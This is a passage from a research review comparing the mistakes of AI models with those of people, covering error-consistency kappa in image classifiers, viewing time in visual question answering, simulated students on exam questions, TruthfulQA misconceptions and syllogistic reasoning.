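More data did not always help, however. Training on 14 million images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million lowered the larger vision transformer's kappa from 0.222 to 0.206. A ResNet-50 scored 0.208 after ordinary training and 0.211 after training that drew on 940 million images. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, raised a ResNet-50's kappa from 0.178 to 0.240 without extra photographs, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 50%.

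Data alone also seems unlikely to explain CLIP's lead. Noisy Student (480 million parameters) had trained on 300 million images and was the most accurate model, at 83%, but its kappa was only 0.169. To isolate what made CLIP different, Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels, which helped very little. A ResNet-50 trained on captions, as CLIP was, also did poorly. Combining a transformer with caption training seems to matter more than either does separately.

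The content of the training images also explains much of the agreement between networks. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 with a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. On silhouettes, however, the two values were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67. The researchers suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, which are cues that happen to predict the labels in those images.

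On the sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, people were more accurate than most models, and a model's accuracy predicted its kappa almost perfectly. On the other twelve sets, the better models matched or exceeded people's accuracy, and further gains in accuracy did not make their errors more human-like.

The limit on kappa rises as a model approaches human accuracy and falls once the model exceeds it, which would produce a pattern like this by itself. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes, about the same benchmark, that a model's kappa with people has to approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. Noisy Student's score may be low partly because it made so few mistakes.

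The limit can't explain everything, because it allows a high kappa but doesn't cause one. On sketches, CLIP and one of the models trained on 940 million images came close to the kappa between humans. Some of the data-rich models also agreed more with people than with standard networks, which no earlier model had done. On sketches, at least, these models made mistakes on the same images as people.

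### Images that newer models had not seen

By 2025 the best models had been trained on web data that included plenty of blurred and noisy pictures, so the distortions in such benchmarks were no longer new to them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six stranger ones. These included rebuilding photographs as mosaics of other photographs and covering them with geometric shapes or small stickers cut from other pictures. Nineteen people each classified 600 images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one.

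The average participant got 47% right and the best 55%. EVA-G (about 1 billion parameters) got 68%, while a ResNet-50 got 20%. The models' kappas with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, although the paper's main text gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that newer models are more accurate but no more human-like. They suspect that some models use parts of the background that people ignore. GPT-4o tended to name whatever was on the stickers and miss the object behind them.

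When people are right about half the time, as in this experiment, the factor in the copying formula is 1 whatever the model's accuracy, so kappa can be read directly as a copied share. This makes it easier to compare weak and strong models' agreement with people than on images people find easy.

But two features of the design make the range of kappas hard to interpret. Only one participant classified each image, so the study has no measure of agreement between people, and a kappa of 0.45 might be close to what a second person would have scored. Li and colleagues also describe comparing each model with the complete list of human answers, which mixes five strengths of distortion. Images that are hard for people and models alike then raise kappa, as the blurred cats and dogs did. The 2021 study largely avoided this by calculating kappa separately at each strength, so the similar ranges in the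 two studies do not show that models' agreement with people has stayed the same.

### How precise is a measured kappa?

The kappas above are estimates, and a different sample of images would have given different figures. Early studies often reported kappas for individual models without saying how much they might vary between samples. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. For an experiment with 400 images, they draw 400 from that set at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate kappa. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

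The intervals are wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 trials, about as large as the whole difference between people and models in the 2021 study. A sample of 160 images, as in the silhouette and line-drawing experiments, gives a wider interval. Intervals also widen when both parties are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In those cases, small samples tend to underestimate kappa, because a sample in which one party makes no mistakes counts as 0.

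Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials per person or model, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. Their theory favours 50% accuracy, but they advise a higher level because participants lose motivation when they fail too often. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people on fragmented objects and compared accuracy rather than error consistency, partly because measuring error consistency can take hundreds of trials per condition.

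Klein and colleagues then recalculated the results for the 52 models with intervals. People still agreed with each other more than with any model, and CLIP was still the best model. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, any of the top ten models could have been second.

The overall ranking was steadier than that suggests. Across 10,000 resamples, its average correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so on average about 94% of pairs kept their order. The data can distinguish models near the top from models near the bottom, but not models a few places apart.

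Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is also a stricter test than necessary. All the models classified the same images, so an unusually hard sample tends to lower all their scores together, and the difference between two models can be more certain than either score. *HumanDec* (2026) therefore compares two models on the same 2,000 random draws. It also draws the participants at random, which matters because people differ in how much they agree with each other. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tests how people and models group the separate elements of a picture, kappa between two people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Most of the 2021 data has only four participants per set, so the human benchmark depends a good deal on who took part.

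### Comparing a small and a large model with people

A small model is usually less accurate than a large one, so the highest kappa each can reach on the same images differs. Suppose people and the large model are each right on 80% of the images, and the small model on 40%. A kappa of 0.25 would be close to the small model's maximum but only a quarter of the large model's. If the large model scored 0.35, it would look more human-like, but the small model could not have reached that score however closely its errors matched people's.

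*AppCon-Bench* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It tests how vision-language models judge the appearance of materials. Models with 27 to 38 billion parameters tended to be more accurate than smaller ones and to agree more with people. People outperformed every model in four of the five tasks, so the larger models were generally closer to human accuracy, which raised the highest kappa they could reach. The same items may also be hard for both larger models and people, but the overall trend can't distinguish between these explanations.

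The bias is reversed for models stronger than people, and a larger model can look less human simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Such models can still agree closely with people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the strongest models had kappas of 0.54 to 0.59 with a panel of ten people, higher than the average kappa between two people. The most typical participant scored 0.616 against the panel. On that task, the best models of 2026 are within the human range, which none of the 52 models had reached on average in 2021.

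A fair comparison would therefore match accuracies first. Researchers can adjust the strength of an image distortion until the small model, the large model and the participants score about the same. But each may then need a different strength, and kappa has to be computed on identical images. Researchers can instead choose images that people get right about half the time and convert each kappa into a copied share. Either way, detecting differences as small as those between the larger and smaller models in the 2021 table requires well over 1,000 trials and a paired test.

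Kappa doesn't account for which wrong answers the model and the person give, so *HumanDec* also measures how often they chose the same wrong category on the images they both got wrong.

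## Visual questions answered at a glance or with time to look

In most of the image experiments so far, people saw a picture for a fraction of a second and then named an object. An overseer usually has a question to answer and can look for as long as needed. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra viewing time changes people's mistakes, and whether it changes which models make the same ones.

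They first read 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for its participants. When such a paper reports that a model outperforms people, readers can rarely tell how long those people had to look at the pictures.

### Four human scores for the same questions

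Kang and colleagues took 960 questions, 96 from each of ten existing sets. Some ask how two objects relate to each other, some ask which caption fits a picture, and some ask about small details in large photographs. They kept each question's correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Of the study's 153 participants, 100 took part online, 20 took part in a laboratory, and 33 answered 192 of the questions with all the original options. The picture stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move, or until the participant moved on, typically after two or three seconds. The question appeared either before or after the picture. Combining the two viewing times with the two orders gave four conditions, and the online participants covered every question in each.

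| Condition | Picture | Question | Accuracy | Kappa of one person with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before and after | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Free viewing | self-paced | after | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Guided search | self-paced | before and after | 81.0% | 0.63 |

Knowing the question in advance helped mainly when people had time to use it. It raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points when people viewed the image at their own pace, but by only 1.8 when they saw it for 80 milliseconds. On one set of questions, about photographs of everyday scenes, people scored 24 points higher when they knew the question and could look for as long as they liked than when they had only the 80-millisecond view.

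Which models outscore people also depends on the condition people were tested in. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 outscored people who glimpsed the pictures, but only 6 outscored people in guided search. A researcher who wants a small model "as accurate as a person" could pick quite different models depending on which condition they use for comparison.

People can score higher than they did even in guided search. Guided-search participants scored 61% on V*, a set of questions about tiny details, whereas the paper that introduced V* reports 99% for people. Kang and colleagues fixed the size of the pictures and allowed no zooming, and they suspect some targets were too small to see. V* and two other sets with fine detail or street scenes account for 76% of the questions that the stronger models got right and most guided-search participants got wrong. Many of the human mistakes in this comparison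 may therefore be due to how the pictures were displayed.

### Which viewers a model's errors resemble

Of the 20 models, six are dual encoders and 14 are autoregressive vision-language models. A dual encoder, such as CLIP, turns the picture and each possible answer into separate lists of numbers, then picks the answer whose list best matches the picture's. An autoregressive vision-language model passes both the encoded picture and the question to a language model, which writes the answer one piece at a time.

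A dual encoder processes the picture separately from the question, so it might miss the same details as a person who glimpsed the picture before reading the question. An autoregressive model might make mistakes more like those of someone who knew what to look for.

To test this, Kang and colleagues took the majority answer of the online participants for each question in each condition. They counted the questions on which either the model or the majority was right and the other wrong, and compared that count with chance:

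disagreement ratio = observed disagreements / disagreements expected by chance

The ratio equals 1 − kappa, so a lower ratio means more shared errors. In the earlier invented example, the person and the small model disagreed on 26 items, compared with 38 expected by chance. The ratio is 26/38, or 0.68, and kappa is 0.32.

The dual encoder SigLIP is right 59.5% of the time. If it made its errors at random, it would disagree with the glimpse majority on about 430 questions and with the guided-search majority on about 410. It actually disagrees with the glimpse majority on about 370, which is 0.87 times the number expected from random errors and its lowest ratio for any condition.

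Five of the six dual encoders came closest to people in the glimpse condition, and the sixth to people in the cued glimpse condition. Among the autoregressive models, eight came closest to people in guided search, three to those in free viewing, and the three least accurate to those in one of the glimpse conditions. Gemini-3.8-Flash was right 93.5% of the time, far more often than people in any condition, but its errors overlapped most with those people made in guided search.

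SigLIP was closest only in relative terms. Its ratio of 0.87 means a kappa of 0.13 with people who glimpsed the pictures, while those people had a kappa of 0.37 with one another. The best kappa for any model and condition was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one guided-search participant and the rest. Differences in accuracy also limit a model's kappa, as they did for the image classifiers, so part of that gap may not reflect different errors. The strongest models in *More Accurate, Less Human* had kappas above 0.4 on a different visual task, so 0.4 is not a general limit.

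### How much of the pattern is accuracy?

All six dual encoders (57–64% correct) were less accurate than all 14 autoregressive models (66–94%). Among people, those who glimpsed the pictures were also the least accurate. A model might resemble these people just by getting more questions wrong, so Kang and colleagues ran three checks.

In the first, they sorted the questions into five groups by how hard people found them, then shuffled each model's right and wrong answers within each group. Shuffling preserves a model's accuracy and its tendency to do worse on hard questions, but removes any finer match with people. This controls for shared difficulty, the problem in the example of the blurred cats and dogs. Every shuffled model leaned towards the glimpse. For five of the six dual encoders, this lean was no stronger before shuffling than after. Nine of the 14 autoregressive models, including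 all the strongest, leaned towards guided search by more than shuffling could explain.

The second check paired each of four dual encoders with each of four strong autoregressive models. For each pair, the researchers deleted questions that only the autoregressive model had answered correctly until the two accuracies were within a point. After that, the autoregressive model still matched guided search best in only 6 of the 16 pairs, and the dual encoder did in none. Part of the autoregressive models' match with guided search evidently came from their higher accuracy.

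In the third check, the models answered without the picture, since a language model can sometimes guess the answer from the question. Accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, and the errors no longer resembled those of any particular viewing condition. The difference between the two types of model remained among the questions each model missed without the picture, so that difference depends on what the models get from the picture.

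Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the details are fragile. Each majority is based on four to nine people. Only 5 of the 20 models kept the same closest condition in at least 80% of random resamples of the questions. People who glimpse a picture also agree less with one another, which lowers any model's kappa with them. After a rough correction for this, only 4 of the 14 autoregressive models still matched guided search best.

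The evidence supports the broad conclusion that strong autoregressive models share more errors with unhurried viewers than their accuracy predicts. It gives no reason to think that dual encoders process pictures the way people do at a glance. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) covered a third of each picture at a time and found that recent models sometimes depend on different regions than people do, even though the models' descriptions are about as good as the best human ones.

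### Small models that outscore people

The autoregressive models with published sizes range from under 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of resamples in which the closest condition stayed the same.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Closest human condition | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoLLaVA | under 1 billion | 66% | cued glimpse | 52% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 1 billion | 76% | free viewing | 67% |
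| PaliGemma-3B | 3 billion | 70% | glimpse | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 83% | free viewing | 63% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7 billion | 69% | glimpse | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 88% | guided search | 86% |
| LLaMA3.2-11B | 11 billion | 75% | guided search | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13 billion | 72% | guided search | 64% |

In both the Qwen and LLaVA families, the larger model is closer to guided search, but it is also more accurate, so size may not be the cause. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the questions until LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 88% of the time, it came closest to guided search in 19 of 20 attempts. The glimpse-like errors of small models therefore seem to depend mostly on how many questions they miss.

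Qwen2.5-3B scored higher than people even in guided search, 83.4% to 81.0%. Anyone using it as a weak stand-in for those participants would have an overseer slightly better than the people it replaced.

However, that lead depends on the questions having only two options. The order reversed on the 192 questions that people also answered in their original format, mostly with about four options.

| | Two options | Original options |
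|---|---|---|
| People, guided search | 73.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 72.1% |

People scored lower in the original format than in the two-option format mostly because they made fewer lucky guesses. If everyone either knows the answer or guesses at random, people knew the answer to 47% of the questions with two options and 44% in the original format. The same calculation gives 63% and 35% for Qwen2.5-3B. The additional distractors evidently misled the small model far more than they misled people, and its errors also stopped resembling those of guided search. With 192 questions, the 6-point human lead in the original format is uncertain, but the small model's steep drop is clear. The two-option format common in oversight experiments can therefore make a small model look stronger relative to people than it would on the full question.

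### Telling a model how a person sees

Researchers could try asking a small model to make human mistakes if it doesn't make them unprompted. Kang and colleagues gave 12 models the same pictures and questions, but told them to predict how someone would answer after seeing the picture under a stated condition, such as a viewing time of only 80 milliseconds.

The instruction to predict a described viewer's answers changed between 9% and 60% of a model's answers but did not make its errors more like those of humans. On average, the predictions were slightly less similar to the described people's answers than the models' ordinary answers were. Human accuracy varied by 14 points across the conditions, while the accuracy of the predictions varied by at most 3. Whichever viewer the prompt described, Qwen2.5-3B's predictions were closest to the answers people gave with free viewing, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's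 were closest to those given after a glimpse.

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) reached a similar result with 14 other models. It used photographs from a 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues, in which four people had named objects at eight levels of blur. The models saw either a blurred photograph or a sharp one with a statement that they had the eyesight that would produce that blur. At the strongest blur, people could only guess. Models that were shown the sharp photograph and told their eyesight was equally poor still named 84–98% of the objects.

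Blurring the photographs lowered every model's accuracy, and seven models lost as much accuracy as people did. Models and people also made errors on many of the same photographs. The highest kappa between a model and people was 0.35, close to the 0.40 between two people.

Chen then examined the internal activity of three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A simple classifier could identify the object from that activity just as well when the prompt described poor eyesight as when it didn't, so the models still had the information that a person with poor eyesight would have missed. Blurring the images themselves removed much of that information.

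According to *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025), models still answer as if they had normal colour vision even when the prompt explains colour blindness or includes example pictures. Chen asked three leading models to arrange coloured caps as a colour-blind person would, and they produced the right kind of error in 13 to 44 of 60 attempts. When Chen left out the description of colour blindness and recoloured the caps instead, they did so in 54 to 59.

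Prompting sometimes makes a model err like people when its training data describes the human error. Optical illusions rarely misled the three leading models, but the models could estimate fairly well how often people are misled. Telling one of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, to answer as a young adult raised its susceptibility from 20% to 84% of the human level, and its new errors tended to fall on the illusions that fool people. Chen regards this as recall of a known effect. Such recall is little help to a researcher who wants a stand-in for people because nobody has yet measured the human errors.

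Degrading the input is more promising. When Chen filtered text to imitate the eyesight of 56 people with low vision, five of seven models matched the group's average reading limit. But the filter predicted individual readers less accurately than a simple rule based on their eye-chart results.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy and some models get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Two models were tested on both this exam and the HumanVQA questions, with opposite results.

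| | People | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanVQA, guided search | 81% | 88% | 94% |
| Humanity's First Exam | 91% | 75% | 87% |

The tests differ in several ways. For example, two fifths of the exam's questions have no picture, and people answered only a quarter of them. But the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions would push the results in this direction anyway. They kept a candidate only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then answered each of the 315 candidates, and a question was kept only if at least three of them got it right. Checks for ambiguity left 136 questions, each with three variants in the final exam.

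To see what such a filter does, suppose a person and a model each get 800 of 1,000 questions right. If their errors are independent, both miss 40 questions and the model alone misses 160. If they share most of their errors, both might miss 150 and the model alone only 50. Kappa is 0 in the first case and about 0.69 in the second. If the filter keeps only the questions that the model missed and the person got right, the person scores 100% and the model 0% in both cases. The filter has removed every shared mistake, so we can't tell from the remaining questions how many there were.

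The real filter was looser, and 16 of the 18 models in the results were released after the questions were finished. But the filter still removed evidence of human error. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, so the filter excluded that question. Models make similar mistakes. In 8% of their wrong answers, they accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed. The exam is good evidence that models fail where people succeed, but it can't show how often both fail on the same question.

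Kelly and colleagues also compared whole categories, using the human answers to all 315 candidates. People did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and best on pictures (84%). The models showed the reverse order, scoring 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The first filter may exaggerate this contrast. To make a strong model fail on a text task, an author may need a fiddly question that people without tools also get wrong, whereas an easy picture may be enough to make it fail on vision.

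The filter probably doesn't fully explain the contrast, because extra time also helps people and models in different ways. People in HumanVQA gained most from time to look. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, the share of question groups it answered correctly every time rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on pictures.

Small models don't quite fit the overall contrast, because they fail on simple text procedures as well as on pictures. The smallest models from three companies made 111 of the 132 text failures, and in 42 of the 132 the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down something else. People also made clerical slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. Small models and people may therefore make similar mistakes, but nobody has checked whether they slipped on the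 same questions.

In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models six sets of chart-reading questions. Most came from tests of human ability, where questions aren't chosen by whether models fail them. Every model's errors differed reliably from people's. Pix2Struct, with 0.3 billion parameters, scored about as well as people on misleading charts when it gave a usable answer, but 42 points below them on the ordinary charts in the same test.

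## Exam questions and popular misconceptions

An exam question with four options has three wrong answers, so researchers can check whether a person and a model that both get it wrong choose the same wrong answer. Kappa does not measure this.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) uses a question of this kind. Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes below in a boat at constant speed. At that moment a drone sets off across the river, also at constant speed. Is the drone's speed for Alice (A) greater than for Roberto, (B) equal, (C) impossible to determine without knowing the speeds, or (D) less?

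The answer is A. The drone flies straight across, at right angles to the boat, so from the boat it also drifts backwards. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, Alice sees the drone moving at 5. About 84% of 267 physics students got this right, and 9% chose B, the most common wrong answer. GPT-5.2 chose C in all 30 attempts. It wrongly described the drone's path in the drawing as partly following the river, then applied the correct physics to that path.

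A student who chose B had probably misunderstood relative motion, while GPT-5.2 had misread a drawing.

### Counting shared wrong answers

The simplest measure is the match rate, which is how often a model's wrong answer is also the wrong answer students choose most often. A model that picks at random among three wrong answers will match a third of the time.

Students who get a question wrong don't always choose the most common wrong answer. Suppose 60 of 100 students answer correctly, and the other 40 split 24, 10 and 6 over the three wrong options. Those 40 students then choose the most common wrong answer 60% of the time. A model that chose it in 45% of its errors would do so more often than chance (33%) but less often than the students. A model that always chose it would make less varied errors than the students do.

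Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected multiple-choice questions and the share of students who chose each option. They found a moderate correlation between the probability a model gave each wrong answer and the share of students who chose it. When a model answered wrongly, it tended to pick the wrong answer that students chose most often. Both small and large models showed this pattern, so the researchers suggest that small models could help test designers write wrong answers for multiple-choice questions.

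Random choice would give a match rate of one third, a baseline the paper doesn't state. The models' match rates dropped when they scored each option separately, so the match depends partly on how researchers present the question. A large model gets fewer questions wrong, so its match rate comes from a smaller and probably harder set of questions. Similar rates therefore don't show that a small and a large model would make the same mistakes on the same questions.

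### Later studies find less agreement

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to play pupils answering 631 mathematics questions from a US national assessment. The most popular wrong answer in each simulated class matched that of real pupils only about 31% to 47% of the time. The paper calls this modestly above chance, which it puts at 25% for questions with four options and 20% for those with five. But those figures count the correct option as a possible match. Excluding it raises chance to 33% and 25%, so the lowest match rates are roughly what guessing would produce.

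*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested the effect of size more directly. The researchers gave 1,053 questions on reading, US history and economics to 18 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models can favour an option because of its position, so the researchers asked each question four times, with each option appearing once in each position. They then adjusted each model's overall confidence to fit the human answers as closely as possible.

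The models were compared with a baseline that was given the correct answer and treated all three distractors as equally likely choices. Only a few very large models came closer to the human answers than this baseline, and only on the easiest reading questions for learners of English. Smaller models were no better than larger ones at predicting which distractors people chose. On one question with a very popular distractor, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave that option almost no probability.

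This result doesn't flatly contradict Liu and colleagues, because the test is stricter. A model can rank the distractors as students do and still do worse than the baseline if it gives them the wrong probabilities. A single adjustment has to correct both its confidence in the right answer and how it spreads probability over the wrong ones. But the result means that a small model's probabilities poorly predict how many students will choose each distractor.

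The physics test was unpublished when Tufino and colleagues ran their experiment, so the models could not have learned the questions or the usual wrong answers to them. None of the three models is small, but their errors are informative. The students averaged 62%. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, scored 73%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%.

The paper lists the most common wrong answer of each model and of the students for all 21 questions. In 7 of the 20 cases where a model got a question wrong at least once, its most common wrong answer was also the students', which is close to chance. In 9 cases a model gave the same wrong answer in at least 40% of its attempts, but that answer was never the students' most common wrong answer.

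### Simulated students

Models are better at predicting which questions students find hard than which mistakes students make. For each mathematics question, Acquaye and colleagues simulated a class of 300 pupils at four levels of ability and compared the share of simulated pupils who answered correctly with the share of real pupils who did. The correlation reached 0.82 for the oldest pupils when the researchers averaged the results from three Gemma models. Asking a model directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly gave correlations near zero.

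They conclude that models that are weaker at mathematics simulate pupils better, because a model that can easily answer every question has difficulty reproducing a struggling pupil's results. The individual figures only partly support this.

| Model | Its own accuracy | Correlation with real pupils, grades 4 / 8 / 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 0.69 / 0.61 / 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 0.42 / 0.44 / 0.44 |
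| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 0.60 / 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.60 / 0.62 / 0.51 |

Llama-3.1-8B is weaker at mathematics than both Qwen models but simulates pupils worse than either, so the Gemma models' weaker mathematics may not be why they do well. The two Qwen models are equally accurate at mathematics and simulate pupils about equally well, although one has eight times as many parameters.

Other researchers had less success with role-play. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), telling 21 models to answer as a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the US medical licensing exam questions that were hardest for people. The prompts may explain part of the difference between the studies. Li and colleagues deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, while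 Acquaye and colleagues described what pupils at each level can do.

A simulated student with a realistic score may still make unrealistic mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested 11 models on 489 questions and found no combination of model and prompt that matched average pupils across subjects and grades. Naming a grade in the prompt brought some scores closer to those of real pupils. But Kochmar told Education Week (2025) that simulated students "fail in different ways than humans", and they did not reliably show familiar misconceptions such as those about the order of operations. *Simulating Students’ Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* found that simulated errors were more varied but less like students' errors on the problems students struggle with most.

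Training on student data can improve predictions of question difficulty. *SMART* (2025) trained simulated students to give answers that fit a stated ability and the difficulty of the question, and predicted the difficulty of new questions better than earlier methods. But this training requires human answers, which removes some of the cost advantage of using a model.

### Popular misconceptions and model size

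*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) starts from false beliefs that many people hold. It contains 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition that some people would answer falsely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

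Larger models gave more false answers in general. These are the figures for GPT-3:

| Parameters | False answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 63% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 68% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 76% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 98% | 18% |

The scoring counts "no comment" and irrelevant truths as true, so a small model could seem truthful by not answering the question. Close to 80% of informative answers were false at every model size. Most of the trend in the table therefore comes from larger models giving informative answers more often.

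Evasion can't explain the whole trend, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they had to choose an answer. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 12 percentage points lower on that version than a related model with 125 million.

Lin and colleagues also chose questions in a way that counted against the largest model. To get 437 of the questions, they wrote candidates and discarded any that GPT-3 175B consistently got right. On the other 380, truthfulness still fell from the smallest GPT-3 to the 6.7-billion-parameter version, but then rose slightly at 175 billion parameters.

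The benchmark can't show how closely models match people, because nobody measured how many people hold each false belief. Its human baseline is one participant with internet access, who answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions truthfully. It does show that a small model can fail to repeat a human misconception because it hasn't learned it. If researchers had used the smallest GPT-3 to simulate superstitious people, its answers would have shown too little superstition.

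Later training changed the trend. Anthropic trained models to behave as if they always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. After this training, truthfulness on the multiple-choice version rose with size among the largest models, while larger models without it still did worse. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, also improved with size among its largest versions, though slowly.

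By 2024 several large open models trained on preferences scored between 51% and 67%, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). A model's size therefore no longer indicates how many popular misconceptions it will repeat, unless we also know how its developers trained it.

### Why would a model choose the same wrong answer?

A model might share a person's mistake because it learned the mistake from human writing, or because the wrong answer is close enough to the truth to tempt anyone who reasons about the question. A pupil who works out 2 + 3 × 4 from left to right gets 20 instead of 14, and so does any program that works from left to right, even one built without examples of pupils' work. But no reasoning leads from a broken mirror to seven years of bad luck, so a model that gives this answer almost certainly learned it from people.

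Lin and colleagues tested whether the false answers came from misconceptions or from awkward questions. They changed one to three words in each question, keeping its form but making it no longer involve a misconception. Larger models then did better than smaller ones. When the researchers instead reworded the original questions without changing their meaning, truthfulness hardly changed, and the largest models still did worse. This is good evidence that the misconceptions caused many of the errors. The evidence is less decisive for misconceptions that are also plausible, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

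The physics tests give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Tufino and colleagues cite earlier work by Wheeler and Scherr, who found that a chatbot's wrong answers on the Force Concept Inventory often matched common student misconceptions. That test has been public for decades, and its questions and answers are online. On the unpublished test, the resemblance mostly disappeared. If the wrong answers students favour would tempt any reasoner, they should have tempted the models on a new test too. But the models given the unpublished test were also newer and stronger, and most of their errors came from misreading drawings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having seen the material.

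Liu and colleagues found similar results for small and large models, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. If models simply copied human errors, larger ones should match students more often, because they learn more from text. Later training could hide such a trend, however, as it did on TruthfulQA. Säuberli and colleagues found that the models they tested resembled one another far more than they resembled people, so models and students often choose different wrong answers. This counts against the second explanation as a full account.

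Learning from text therefore better explains why small models repeat well-known false beliefs. On ordinary exam questions, their mistakes often match students' mistakes at close to the rate expected by chance, so there is little to explain.

A better test would use questions where the popular wrong answer is far from the truth and another wrong option is close to it. For example, people use practically all of their brain, but a popular myth is that they use only 10%. If the options were 100%, 90%, 50% and 10%, a model that chose 10% would probably have learned the myth, while one that chose 90% would only have come close to the right answer. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-J this question without options, it answered about 20%.

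## Syllogisms and logical fallacies in models of different sizes

Some logic problems mislead people even though they contain every fact needed to solve them. Psychologists have recorded these errors since the early 20th century, so researchers can check whether a small model's mistakes are the same as people's.

### Syllogisms and belief bias

A syllogism is an argument with two premises that share a term and a conclusion that links the other two terms. For example, if every baker is an artist and some bakers are chemists, then some artists are chemists. This argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Each premise takes one of four forms ("all", "some", "no" or "some are not"), and its terms can come in either order, so there are 64 possible pairs of premises. By the traditional count, 27 of these pairs have a valid conclusion and 37 have none.

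Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, illustrate it with two arguments that have the same invalid form. The first is that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The second is that all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. The argument about roses is easier to accept because its conclusion is true. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

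### Which human errors larger models escaped

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, gave all 64 pairs of premises to four sizes of Google's PaLM 2, from smallest to largest: XXS, XS, Small and Large. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 139 people chose from eight conclusions and "nothing follows". The terms had no obvious connection (hunters, analysts and swimmers, for instance), so believability had little influence on the answers.

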